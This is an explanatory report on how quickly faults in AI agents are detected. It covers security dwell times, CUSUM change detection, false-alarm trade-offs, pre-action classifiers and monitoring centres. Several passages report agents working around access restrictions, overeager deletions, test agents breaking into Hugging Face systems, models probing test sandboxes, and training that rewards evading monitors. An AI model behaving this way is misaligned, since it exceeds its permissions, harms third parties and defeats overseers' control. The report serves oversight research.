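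Counts of AI incidents also rise when a company spends more on detection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, calls this "detection investment bias" and lists it among the problems with using the incident counts that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose. The criteria for detecting and reporting an incident may change between periods too, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean that more went wrong.

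*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) notes that if none of an operator's measurements can distinguish a fault from normal operation, the expected time to detection is infinite unless the measurements change. In practice, someone discovers such a fault by adding a monitor, noticing the harm elsewhere, or reading the outputs. The paper also distinguishes faults that an available signal could reveal, if anyone checked it, from faults that no available signal could reveal. The shop's wrong promises are faults of the first kind once the shop stores conversations.

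A system's age also limits the delays that can be recorded for it. If the shop's agent has been live for 60 days, no fault in it can yet have a recorded delay of more than 60 days, however bad the monitoring is. Figures for new systems therefore tend to understate delays, and figures for recent months tend to rise as old faults are found. Last month's average can be fairly compared with last year's only if faults from both periods had the same length of time to be found.

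Publishing the whole spread of delays is better than publishing one average. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one production agent system, suggests that operators report percentiles, such as the delay that 90% of failures do not exceed. In the ten-fault example, the 90th percentile would have shown the slow cases that the median hid. But percentiles, like averages, leave out faults that nobody found.

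To measure what share of faults its monitors miss, an operator needs a known number of faults. It can insert them itself, as Dubey did, and record which ones trigger an alert and after how long. Security teams do something similar with simulated attacks. *A hollowed out data layer is making CISOs fly blind*, an opinion piece in Help Net Security, cites a report by the vendor Picus Security that draws on more than 160 million simulations and found that organisations detect one attack in seven. Picus has a commercial interest in that result, and simulated attacks may differ from real ones. But because the total number of simulated attacks is known, this method gives a detection rate, which a list of discovered attacks can't provide. For AI agents, that rate may be too high if inserted faults are easier to catch than natural ones, as they seemed to be in Dubey's tests.

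Another option is to report a range. In the ten-fault example, the company caught 60% of its known faults within a day. If up to ten more might be hidden, the true share is between 30% and 60%. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds of this kind for rates of harm, and they widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. A range this wide isn't very informative, but it is less misleading than a one-hour average.

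### Dwell time in computer security

Security companies have published detection times for years. The two best-known series differ widely, which shows how much a figure depends on its sample.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts the worldwide median dwell time at 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates breaches, based the figure on its own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. In 52% of cases, the victim was the first to find evidence of the intrusion. In 34%, an outside party told the victim, and in 14% the attackers did, usually because they wanted money.

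Intrusions tend to go undetected for much longer when outsiders discover them than when the organisation does. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives a dwell time of about nine days for intrusions detected internally, and a median of 25 days, up from 11 the year before, for those reported by outsiders. The intrusions that outsiders reported may have been harder to find, so better internal monitoring might not cut their dwell time to nine days.

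IBM's figure is more than ten times longer. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, an article on IBM's annual study, gives a mean of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, 247 days in all. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* reports that the total rose 2.5% after five years of improvement. According to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, the study surveyed 602 organisations that had a data security incident between March 2025 and February 2026.

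| | Mandiant | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Latest figure | 14 days of dwell time | 183 days to identify a breach |
| Type of average | Median | Mean |
| Sample | Targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated in 2025 | Survey of 602 organisations with an incident from March 2025 to February 2026 |

A few very long intrusions raise a mean but barely move a median, which probably explains part of the gap. The same effect produced the mean of 36 days and median of one hour in the previous example. The samples also differ, because Mandiant's cases come from organisations that brought in a specialist investigator, while IBM's come from organisations that answered a survey. Neither figure covers all breaches, and both leave out those that nobody has discovered, so neither is a good estimate of how long a typical intrusion lasts.

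Changes over time are also hard to interpret. TechTarget's *News brief* reports that Mandiant's median fell from 416 days about 15 years ago to 11 days in 2024. It attributes the drop to both better monitoring and the spread of attacks such as ransomware, which come to light quickly because the criminals demand payment. The attackers informed the victim in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases for 2025. Some of the decline therefore reflects a change in the crimes rather than better monitoring.

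The recent rise in median dwell time has a similar explanation. It happened even though victims found more of the intrusions themselves in 2025 (52%, compared with 43% in 2024). Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Korean workers who had obtained IT jobs. Both groups had a median dwell time of 122 days. The worldwide median combines their intrusions with those of criminals who announce themselves within days.

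The start of a very long intrusion is also hard to date. Intrusions involving the BRICKSTORM malware lasted 393 days on average, but organizations commonly delete logs after 90 days, so the record of how the attackers got in has usually gone by the time the intrusion is discovered. An investigator who dated the intrusion from the oldest surviving log would report a delay of at most 90 days, which would greatly understate the longest delays.

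The acceptable detection delay depends on how fast an attacker can do damage. CrowdStrike used to recommend detecting an intrusion within one minute, investigating it within ten and fixing it within sixty. It based these targets on breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first machine to a second. The average breakout time was 1 hour and 58 minutes in the company's 2018 report. In its 2026 report, the average for criminal attacks was 29 minutes, and the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike is now dropping the measure, and Columbus found that the company's executives hadn't agreed on a replacement. Security has the longest record of measuring delay, but its specialists still disagree about which measure to use.

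### Figures for AI systems

There seems to be no public, recurring series of detection delays for AI systems comparable to Mandiant's. The few one-off studies measure rather different things.

Ranganathan and colleagues have the best access to internal records. They studied all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. Automatic checks found 115 of them, or 74%, before a customer reported a problem. The durations they publish in hours are for mitigation, not detection. The slowest quarter of incidents took more than about 32 hours to mitigate in April and more than about 49 in May. Confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing the raw data. Most of the incidents were service failures, such as time-outs and exhausted memory, which produce error messages. Only about five were classified as invalid outputs. The 74%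 is therefore a poor guide to how often a company would notice an agent that answers promptly but gets the policy wrong.

*When Errors Become Narratives* studies silent failures in an AI system. People reading the system's output found about 70% of them. Detection took ten to a hundred times longer than repair, and failures lasted longest where no test or observer covered them. These results come from only one system, and because the study selected failures that had been silent, automatic tests were bound to do badly.

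The closest thing to a general figure is a median time to detection of 72 hours, across 36 public incidents that Bajaj collected from court documents, regulatory filings, company reports and the press. The median ranged from 2 hours for infrastructure failures to 720 hours (30 days) for failures in the evaluation process. No monitoring alert went off in 19 of the 36 incidents (53%).

These numbers are shaky. Bajaj labelled the incidents alone, and although a second engineer agreed on the type of failure in a sample of 20, the engineer didn't check the detection times. One of the paper's definitions of a "silent" incident requires discovery weeks to months later. If more than half of the incidents were silent in that sense, the median detection time could not be three days. The sources also include the inquiry into Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting software, which dates from 1999 and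 has little to do with language models. The 72-hour median is best read as a rough description of 36 well-publicised cases.

Public incident databases can't currently supply a better series. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor take their incidents from news articles, which lack the activity logs needed to reconstruct what happened. A news article may give the date on which a company admitted a fault, but without the logs, outsiders can rarely establish when the fault began or when the first alert came. The paper also notes that developers and deployers can collect this information about their own systems.

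The databases are also selective. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters an incident must pass to enter a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record that survives, and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the incident must fit its definitions. If 80% of incidents passed each filter, only 26% would pass all six. The true rates are unknown, but they are higher for dramatic harm to English-speaking victims who complain loudly. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' financial disclosures, similarly warns that relying on media coverage overrepresents large, English-speaking AI companies.

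A fault that an operator finds after eight months and fixes quietly would probably never enter such a database. Operators would have to publish those cases, including when each fault began and how they found it, before anyone could calculate a dwell time for AI systems.

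## Why faster detection costs more false alarms

An operator can detect faults in an AI system sooner by checking it more often or by setting its monitor to raise alerts on weaker evidence. Both changes produce more false alarms, which somebody has to read. The rarer faults are, the more false alarms there are for each correct alert.

### Base rates

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are bad. Its monitor catches 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the healthy ones, a much lower false-alarm rate than the 5% that Dubey used. Every day the monitor raises 9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts point to a real fault. Reviewing them all at 10 minutes each takes about 168 staff hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

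The general formula is

precision = r·p ÷ (r·p + a·(1 − p))

where p is the base rate (the share of sessions that are bad), r is recall and a is the false-alarm rate. When bad sessions are this rare, better recall barely helps, and perfect recall would add only one correct alert a day. For half of the alerts to be correct, the monitor could flag only about 9 healthy sessions in a million, which means a false-alarm rate roughly 110 times lower.

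Checking sooner produces more false alarms. The monitor in this example reads each session once, after it ends. To catch a fault while a session is still running, it would have to check individual steps. If a session has 50 steps and each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 4.9% of healthy sessions will trigger at least one. That is roughly 49,000 sessions a day instead of 1,000. Getting back to 1,000 would require a false-alarm rate of 0.002% per step, and a threshold that strict would miss more real faults.

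Ten minutes per alert may also be optimistic. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents check new clients. A reviewer has to decide whether an agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as practice in sorting alerts.

People also stop using a monitor that interrupts them too often. OpenAI accepted modestly lower recall for higher precision when it trained a model to review programmers' code, reasoning that users bypass a checker that is slow or noisy.

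### Adding up evidence from many sessions

Many faults appear only as a change in a rate. If a model update doubles the share of conversations that contain an error, no single conversation can prove the change, because some conversations contained errors before the update. Statisticians study such cases in a field called quickest change detection. They assume that observations follow one probability distribution until an unknown moment and a different one afterwards, and they look for the rule that raises the alarm soonest for a given rate of false alarms.

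*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off using a series of random numbers whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 at the 500th. Individual numbers vary by far more than that, so nobody could see the change on a plot. A running total of the evidence for a change crosses a threshold of 2 about 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner but also given a false alarm at observation 112.

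The running total is CUSUM, the method that Dubey's monitor applied to the steps of a single run. It can also follow a whole service, with one session per observation. The standard version is

W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + log( f1(x_t) / f0(x_t) ))

- x_t is observation number t, such as whether session t contained a fault.
- f0(x_t) is the probability of that observation while the system is healthy, and f1(x_t) is its probability after the fault begins.
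- log is the natural logarithm. The term is positive if the observation is more likely under the fault and negative if it is more likely under healthy operation.
- W_t is the running total, which starts at zero.
- h is the value of W_t at which the monitor raises the alarm.

The logarithms are negative on average while the system is healthy. After the fault begins, their average is positive, and this positive average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

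D = Σ f1(x) · log( f1(x) / f0(x) )

The sum covers every possible observation. D measures how much evidence of the fault one observation provides on average. If the faulty system behaves almost like the healthy one, D is close to zero.

The threshold h affects both the detection delay and the rate of false alarms. The mean time to a false alarm is at least e^h observations (Veeravalli and Banerjee, *Quickest Change Detection*, 2012). The mean delay is roughly h/D, because the total must reach h and grows by about D with each observation. Raising h therefore lengthens the delay in proportion but makes false alarms exponentially rarer.

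E. S. Page designed CUSUM for quality control in the 1950s, but he didn't prove that it was the best rule. The mathematician Gary Lorden supplied much of the proof in 1971. No rule can be fastest for every possible onset, since a rule that always raises the alarm at observation 500 has no delay if the fault begins then. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains that he therefore judged each rule by its worst-case delay, which is the longest average delay over every possible onset and every possible set of earlier observations. He showed that as the limit on false alarms becomes stricter, CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the lowest possible for any rule under the same limit. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure.

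CUSUM is slowest to detect a change when its total is zero at the onset, because any evidence that has already built up by chance shortens the delay. This worst-case measure is therefore somewhat pessimistic, but CUSUM is also close to optimal under a milder measure that averages over the earlier observations.

### Examining every session or a sample

Suppose a service handles 10,000 sessions a day and 1% of them contain a fault. An update raises the fault rate to 2%. The company accepts an average of one false alarm every 100 days.

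Each faulty session adds log(0.02/0.01), or 0.693, to the total, and each healthy session subtracts 0.0102. Over 100 sessions at the old rate, the total would fall by 0.31 on average if it could go below zero. At the new rate, it rises by 0.39 on average, so D is about 0.0039 per session.

If the company examines every session, it makes 1,000,000 observations in 100 days. It can set the threshold h to log(1,000,000), or 13.8, which gives a delay of 13.8/0.0039, or about 3,530 sessions. If it examines a random 1% instead, it makes only 10,000 observations in 100 days, so a threshold of 9.2 is enough.

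| | Every session | 1% sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions examined per day | 10,000 | 100 |
| Threshold h | 13.8 | 9.2 |
| Delay in examined sessions | 3,530 | 2,350 |
| Delay in time | 8.5 hours | 23.5 days |
| Faulty sessions before the alarm | About 70 | About 4,700 |

The sample makes the delay about 67 times longer, not 100 times, because a monitor that examines fewer sessions has fewer chances to raise a false alarm, so it can use a lower threshold.

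These figures are conservative. Because e^h is only a lower bound on the average time between false alarms, they would come less often than once per 100 days. Setting the thresholds to allow exactly one per 100 days would shorten the delays to roughly four hours and a week, so sampling would still lengthen the delay from hours to days.

By the same formula, if the company examined every session and accepted one false alarm a day, the delay would fall by about a third, from 8.5 hours to about 5.6, but there would be a hundred times as many false alarms. The size of the fault affects the delay much more. If the update raised the fault rate to 10%, and the company had designed its monitor for a change that large, the delay would be about 14 minutes with no extra false alarms.

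An operator that can't afford to examine everything can still do better than a random sample. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) proposes a version of CUSUM that skips observations when the evidence suggests the system is healthy and takes more when it doesn't. In simulations in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution* (2014), skipping half of the observations at random doubled the delay, while skipping half according to the running total added only a small, constant amount. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control* (2024) extends the idea to changes whose exact form isn't known in advance. These results come from statistical models, not AI services, and skipping half of the observations is very different from skipping 99%. But the method seems well suited to a company that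 stores all its conversations and pays mainly for the monitor that reads them.

Rare faults are harder to catch by sampling. In the service with 10 bad sessions in a million, a 1% sample would contain a bad session about once every ten days. Srikumar and Nguyen suggest monitoring high-stakes deployments heavily and others lightly, so an agent checking loan applications would be monitored more closely than one summarising meeting notes. This puts the heaviest monitoring where a missed session would do the most harm, but someone has to know in advance which deployments are risky.

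### Where the theory fails

The formula for CUSUM requires f1, the probability of each observation under a fault that hasn't happened yet. A wrong guess can delay the alarm by months. Suppose the company's monitor is designed for a rise from 1% to 2%, but the fault rate rises only to 1.2%, or 20 extra faulty sessions a day. The total still falls on average, and the alarm would take about five months, compared with about a week for a CUSUM designed for 1.2%.

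One remedy is the generalised likelihood ratio. After each observation, the monitor finds the fault in a chosen family that best explains the recent data and uses it as f1. When false alarms are rare, its detection delay can come close to that of a monitor given the correct fault in advance. This method usually takes more computing because the monitor must recheck earlier observations each time. It also covers only the chosen family of faults, so a monitor that counts wrong refund dates won't detect an agent that starts giving out customers' addresses.

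Sessions may also depend on one another, but the basic theory treats them as independent. If one customer retries a broken request 20 times in a row, the 20 faulty sessions add 13.9 to the total, just enough to raise the alarm. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe extensions in which f0 and f1 depend on earlier observations, but then someone has to model how the sessions are related. Counting affected customers instead of sessions would prevent this false alarm.

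The worked example also assumed that the monitor judges every session correctly. The language-model judge that Dubey tested caught 55% of faults and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cases. With that judge, the share of flagged sessions would rise only from 5.5% to 6% when the fault rate doubled. Even if the monitor examined every session, D would fall to about 0.00023 and the delay would grow from 8.5 hours to almost six days.

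Finally, some faults consist of a single severe act. If an agent deletes a customer database in one step, CUSUM has no series of observations to add up. An older method, the Shewhart chart, compares each observation with a threshold separately. Xie and colleagues report that, for a given false-alarm rate, this method has the best chance of detecting a change at the moment it occurs. But it uses only one event at a time, so the base-rate problem returns. Even an immediate alert would also come after the database had been deleted.

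### How quickly a monitor can catch a hallucination

Some faults last only slightly longer than a single act. A hallucination, a passage in which a language model states something false or unsupported, may end within a sentence. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) applied change detection to such passages. The data came from RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs in which people had marked the hallucinated tokens. The test set had 2,700 outputs, 943 of which contained at least one hallucination.

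Each detector used 33 measurements per token, such as the probability the model had assigned to that token. Itkin set the thresholds so that each detector raised one false alarm per 100 healthy tokens on average. The estimated divergence between healthy and hallucinated tokens was 3.5, which put the lowest possible delay at an estimated log(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. Itkin considers this estimate optimistic because it treats successive tokens as independent, which they aren't.

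| Detector | Mean delay among onsets caught | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, each token separately | 31 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear, each token separately | 18 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a threshold | 13 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

A recurrent network carries information forward from earlier tokens, so it can learn to accumulate evidence much as CUSUM does. It detected faults clearly faster than the linear baseline, but mostly because it scored each token better. A nonlinear detector that scored each token separately achieved most of the same speedup, and adding CUSUM to it cut the delay by another 4.5 tokens.

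Each detector missed most of the onsets, and the delays in the table exclude those misses. When Itkin counted a miss as lasting until the end of the output, the delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Even a delay of 11 to 13 tokens is long, because hallucinated passages averaged about 11 tokens, so a reader would often have seen the whole false claim before the alarm. The false-alarm limit was also loose. Outputs averaged about 120 tokens, so an output with no hallucination would set off about one false alarm. A product would probably need a much stricter limit, and its detector would then catch fewer hallucinations or react later.

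The detectors were so far from the floor because, as Itkin found, the learned score used less than a quarter of the available divergence. Recalibrating its confidence, adding more measurements, or changing the training objective didn't help. These results come from one dataset, but they suggest that better measurements of what the model is doing, perhaps from inside the network, would help more than a better rule for adding up the existing ones.

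### Reviewing actions before or after they run

Reviewing an action before it runs can prevent the harm altogether, but the agent has to wait, and every false alarm interrupts legitimate work.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that reviews requests from Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where most actions need no approval. To act outside it, Codex sends a request to the reviewer, which approves or denies it and gives a reason. After a denial, Codex has to find a safer method or ask the user. OpenAI also stops a run after repeated denials, to make it harder for Codex to game the reviewer.

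This design reduces false alarms by reviewing only the actions most likely to matter. In OpenAI's results, reported in Daniel Vaughan's *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), the reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions sent to it, and interruptions fell to about one two-hundredth of the number under manual approval. In safety tests, it caught 90.3% of overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user asked for. This recall figure is less certain than the approval rate, which OpenAI measured on a sample of its own traffic from March 2026. That traffic contained too few dangerous actions to measure recall, so the safety tests relied partly on synthetic cases.

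Anthropic has a similar system, called auto mode, for its coding agent Claude Code. A classifier, which is a model that sorts its input into categories, examines actions before they run and labels them "allow" or "block". Anthropic had logged cases in which its agents went too far, for example by deleting code branches after misreading an instruction or by attempting changes to a live database.

Its published results show the trade-off between false alarms and misses. According to gu-log (2026), a technology blog, the first of the classifier's two stages wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of 52 real overeager actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough because the sample of overeager actions is small. At a 0.4% false alarm rate, an agent that makes 250 tool calls in a session would still have about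 one call wrongly blocked.

If a second stage worked as well in the service with a million sessions, it would cut the false alerts from 1,000 to about 47 and the correct ones from 9 to about 8. Review would take about 9 hours a day instead of 168, but the monitoring would miss about one more session.

Results on harder cases are much worse. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test of ambiguous tasks, in which authorised and unauthorised targets appeared side by side. The classifier missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked and blocked 19.8% of those it should have allowed. Ordinary work presumably contains fewer such cases, so these figures don't estimate everyday performance, but they show how much a miss rate depends on the actions tested.

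The older alternative is to ask a person to approve each action, but people stop paying attention. Hyrax, a website for developers, describes a test in which people caught 13.6% of 1,053 dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Asking people more often may therefore lead them to stop fewer harmful actions.

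Reviewing a session afterwards lets the reviewer read all of it, including steps that looked harmless until later ones showed their purpose, and a false alarm doesn't hold up the agent. This may well be enough for actions the operator can reverse, such as writing an internal draft or issuing a small refund. The case for checking first is much stronger for deleting a database, sending confidential files or making a large payment. Operators that check first still need to review sessions afterwards, because a check with a 17% miss rate lets through about one in six overeager actions without raising an alert.

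### The cost of checking in real time

An earlier version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which check in real time for requests and answers about dangerous weapons, added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper design. A probe, which is a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, checks all traffic. It adds almost nothing to computing costs because the model has already computed that activity to write its answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

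The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because a flag leads only to a second check. In a trial on live traffic from December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries and used about one-fortieth as much computing as a single, more thorough classifier applied to every query. Srikumar and Nguyen put the overhead of the newer approach at about 1%.

That figure doesn't apply to every kind of monitoring. The classifiers look for a narrow category of content, whereas checking whether an agent followed a company's refund policy requires knowing the policy and the customer's history. A probe also needs access to the inside of the model, which the developer has. A shop that rents the model usually doesn't have that access, so it has to pay for a separate monitor or rely on the developer's.

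Checking a coding agent's actions now costs little enough for the AI developer to absorb. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) says that the classifier uses a small number of extra tokens per tool call, and that most individual and team subscribers no longer pay for them. The costs of storage and human review are harder to reduce. Srikumar and Nguyen warn that a bank that logged every reasoning step and tool call would face impractical costs for storing and processing the records. Every alert that the automatic stages can't settle still needs a person with the time and knowledge to judge it.

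## Central monitoring centres

A company with many AI systems can have each team read its own alerts or send them all to a central monitoring centre, a group of staff who receive telemetry from many deployments and can order a response. A team that reads every trace but has to ask somebody else to stop an agent meets only the first part of this definition.

### The path of an alert

Suppose the online shop belongs to a retail group with 50 shops. Each shop runs a refund agent, and the group sends all the agents' traces to one centre. One agent pays a £45 refund into a bank account that doesn't match the one on the order.

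In the first stage, intake, the centre receives the trace with the agent's identifier, the model's name and, if the shop records content, the text. It converts the records to a common format. It also has to check that all 50 shops are still sending data, because a shop whose telemetry has failed looks the same as a shop with no problems.

A monitor then gives the trace a category and a severity. The category determines who should read it, here someone who understands payments, and the severity determines how soon. The centre might only count the mildest alerts, queue moderate ones for the next working day, and page an on-call employee at any hour for the most severe. A single £45 payment to an unknown account is probably moderate. Ten payments to the same account in an hour should be severe, but a monitor that rates each session separately would raise ten moderate alerts. The centre therefore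 also needs a program that groups related alerts.

A human analyst then triages the alert, deciding whether it is real, how far the problem extends and who should deal with it. She reads the conversation and finds that the customer asked for the money to go to a new account. She then searches the other 49 shops' records for payments to that account and finds six. A central store of records lets her do this in a minute instead of having to contact every shop.

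The last stage depends on her authority. If she can suspend the refund tool in all 50 shops, the payments stop at once and the agents can still answer questions. If she needs permission from each shop's manager, the losses continue after detection. As a rough guide, stopping is worthwhile when

p·H > C

where p is the probability that the alert is real, H is the harm that stopping would prevent, and C is the cost of stopping. If an hour without refunds costs the group £500 and the fraud could cost it £20,000, she should stop the tool at any probability above 2.5%. Waiting for proof would be a mistake. But if only the £45 were at risk, stopping all refunds would cost more than it saved even if she were certain. This is why a centre needs severity levels and can't treat every alert alike.

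### OpenAI's monitoring of coding agents

OpenAI runs a system of this kind for the coding agents its staff use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) summarises the company's March 2026 account of it. The monitor, built with GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the whole session, including user and developer messages and the agent's replies, chain of thought, tool calls and tool results. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules. Coding agents are a sensitive case because they can access some internal systems, read the code behind safeguards and sometimes try to change it.

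The monitor reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, so the detection delay still depends on the length of the session. It assigns each session a category and a severity, and sends suspicious cases to people. OpenAI acknowledged that faster review would make the system more useful for security and might eventually allow checks before an action runs. The system covers more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the rest comes mainly from custom or local set-ups.

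Over five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden goal of its own. About 1,000 sessions received a moderate rating, and many of those came from employees provoking bad behaviour as a test. That is about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for a small team to read every case properly. If the total was 20 million sessions, it is one alert per 20,000 sessions.

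The main problem OpenAI found was that its agents were too willing to work around restrictions to finish a task. In one case, an agent without the necessary access tried several ways around the restriction before it settled on a permitted method. OpenAI concluded that its instructions had encouraged this and reworded them, which made such cases less common but didn't end them. A centre can use a single alert in this way to make a change that affects other sessions.

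The low number of alerts could mean that the agents rarely misbehave, or that the monitor misses a lot. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every session that employees had reported separately, and others that would probably have gone unnoticed. But employees report only what they notice, so this comparison leaves out faults that both they and the monitor missed. The monitor also performed perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI notes that the test was easier than real traffic in several respects. The company can't yet measure with confidence what share of faults the monitor misses in ordinary use.

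### The changes of August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company's chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on coding agents rather than on research work such as training runs and evaluations. The 99.9% figure was a share of coding traffic, so it did not cover the tests in which this fault occurred.

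OpenAI has since expanded the monitoring. The report lists the new measures under "Changes made", but several were still plans in August.

| | In place | A goal or in development |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Chain-of-thought monitoring of training by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and of evaluations for frontier models, as well as internal coding agents | Monitoring of every workload in which a model has tools |
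| Notice | A system that notifies security and research staff, with a page at any hour for the most severe alerts | Notice within 30 minutes after the monitor finds something |
| Decision | Staff may end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause it if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | A list of behaviours that require escalation, and clearer rules on who may pause, isolate or restart a system |
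| Stopping | Paged staff can end the relevant experiments | Tools to halt all runs of one type together, and automatic termination if nobody answers a page |

The pause rule may be the most important change because it reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, about two weeks before the intrusion, a security tool raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Responders traced it to the same kind of evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Under the August rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, which would have been difficult because the activity was real. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, so it wouldn't have applied if the monitor had rated the June alert as moderate. OpenAI was still working out which behaviours should trigger which response.

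Even if OpenAI meets both of its 30-minute limits, an agent could continue for an hour after the monitor detects a problem. At the rate CrowdStrike's executive gave, it could run about 1,500 commands in that time. Automatic termination would help most at night, when a person may take a while to wake up and read the evidence.

According to OpenAI, the monitoring it had in August would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, the company made this estimate after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had then stopped the run, which the staff chose not to do in June.

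### How Anthropic's arrangements differ

Anthropic stops some actions before anyone reviews them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier the company built for its own evaluations after its models gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests in a third party's environment. The classifier looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Under OpenAI's rule, a person has half an hour to decide, and the agent may still be running during that time.

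If a false alarm stops a test run, Anthropic loses only that run and can usually repeat it. Stopping a customer's agent by mistake might leave an order half placed or a file half edited, so the company would need a larger share of its alarms to be correct before it ended customers' tasks automatically.

Anthropic has deployed a similar classifier in its higher-risk reinforcement learning, but it had to change the design to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade monitoring. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever behaviour scores well. If an alert ended the task with no score, only attempts that the classifier missed could succeed, and training would reinforce them. Using a monitor in training can therefore make it less reliable, a risk that doesn't arise when monitoring a finished model.

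Anthropic monitors most other internal agents offline, by reviewing their transcripts afterwards. By the end of August, offline monitoring covered most internal use of its frontier models as agents. Before the incidents, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of completed transcripts. OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. Both companies had monitored their employees' coding agents more closely than their own tests, perhaps because they trusted the test environments to contain any mistakes.

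Anthropic also asks outside organisations to monitor cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models when those models run with reduced safeguards. Each organisation should give its monitor a description of what the exercise permits, and the monitor should alert a person and end the run if the model exceeds those limits. This leaves monitoring with the people who designed the exercise and know its scope, but there may be nobody who sees the same model's behaviour across all the organisations testing it.

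### Remote-operations centres for driverless cars

Driverless-car companies also have staffed remote centres, and one company has publicly had to deal with many cars requesting help at the same time. When it is unclear what a Waymo robotaxi should do, the car can send a question to a remote worker. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the driving system can use or reject the answer, and that the service doesn't rely on remote drivers. In February 2026, about 70 remote workers were on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the workers were based at four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car.

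These workers don't continuously monitor any vehicle. Waymo contrasts them with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight for its whole duration. A remote worker therefore learns of a problem only if the car's software detects it. For example, the car will send a request for help if its software has low confidence about a dark traffic light, but not if the software makes a mistake with high confidence.

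Remote workers can also give cars wrong answers. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. All seven companies questioned by the senator's staff refused to disclose how often remote workers help their cars. Without that number, outsiders can't work out how many requests a centre should be ready for.

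### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the service, Waymo (2026) gave the following times.

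| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | The first traffic lights fail, and Waymo's cars have no notable difficulty |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up the recall |

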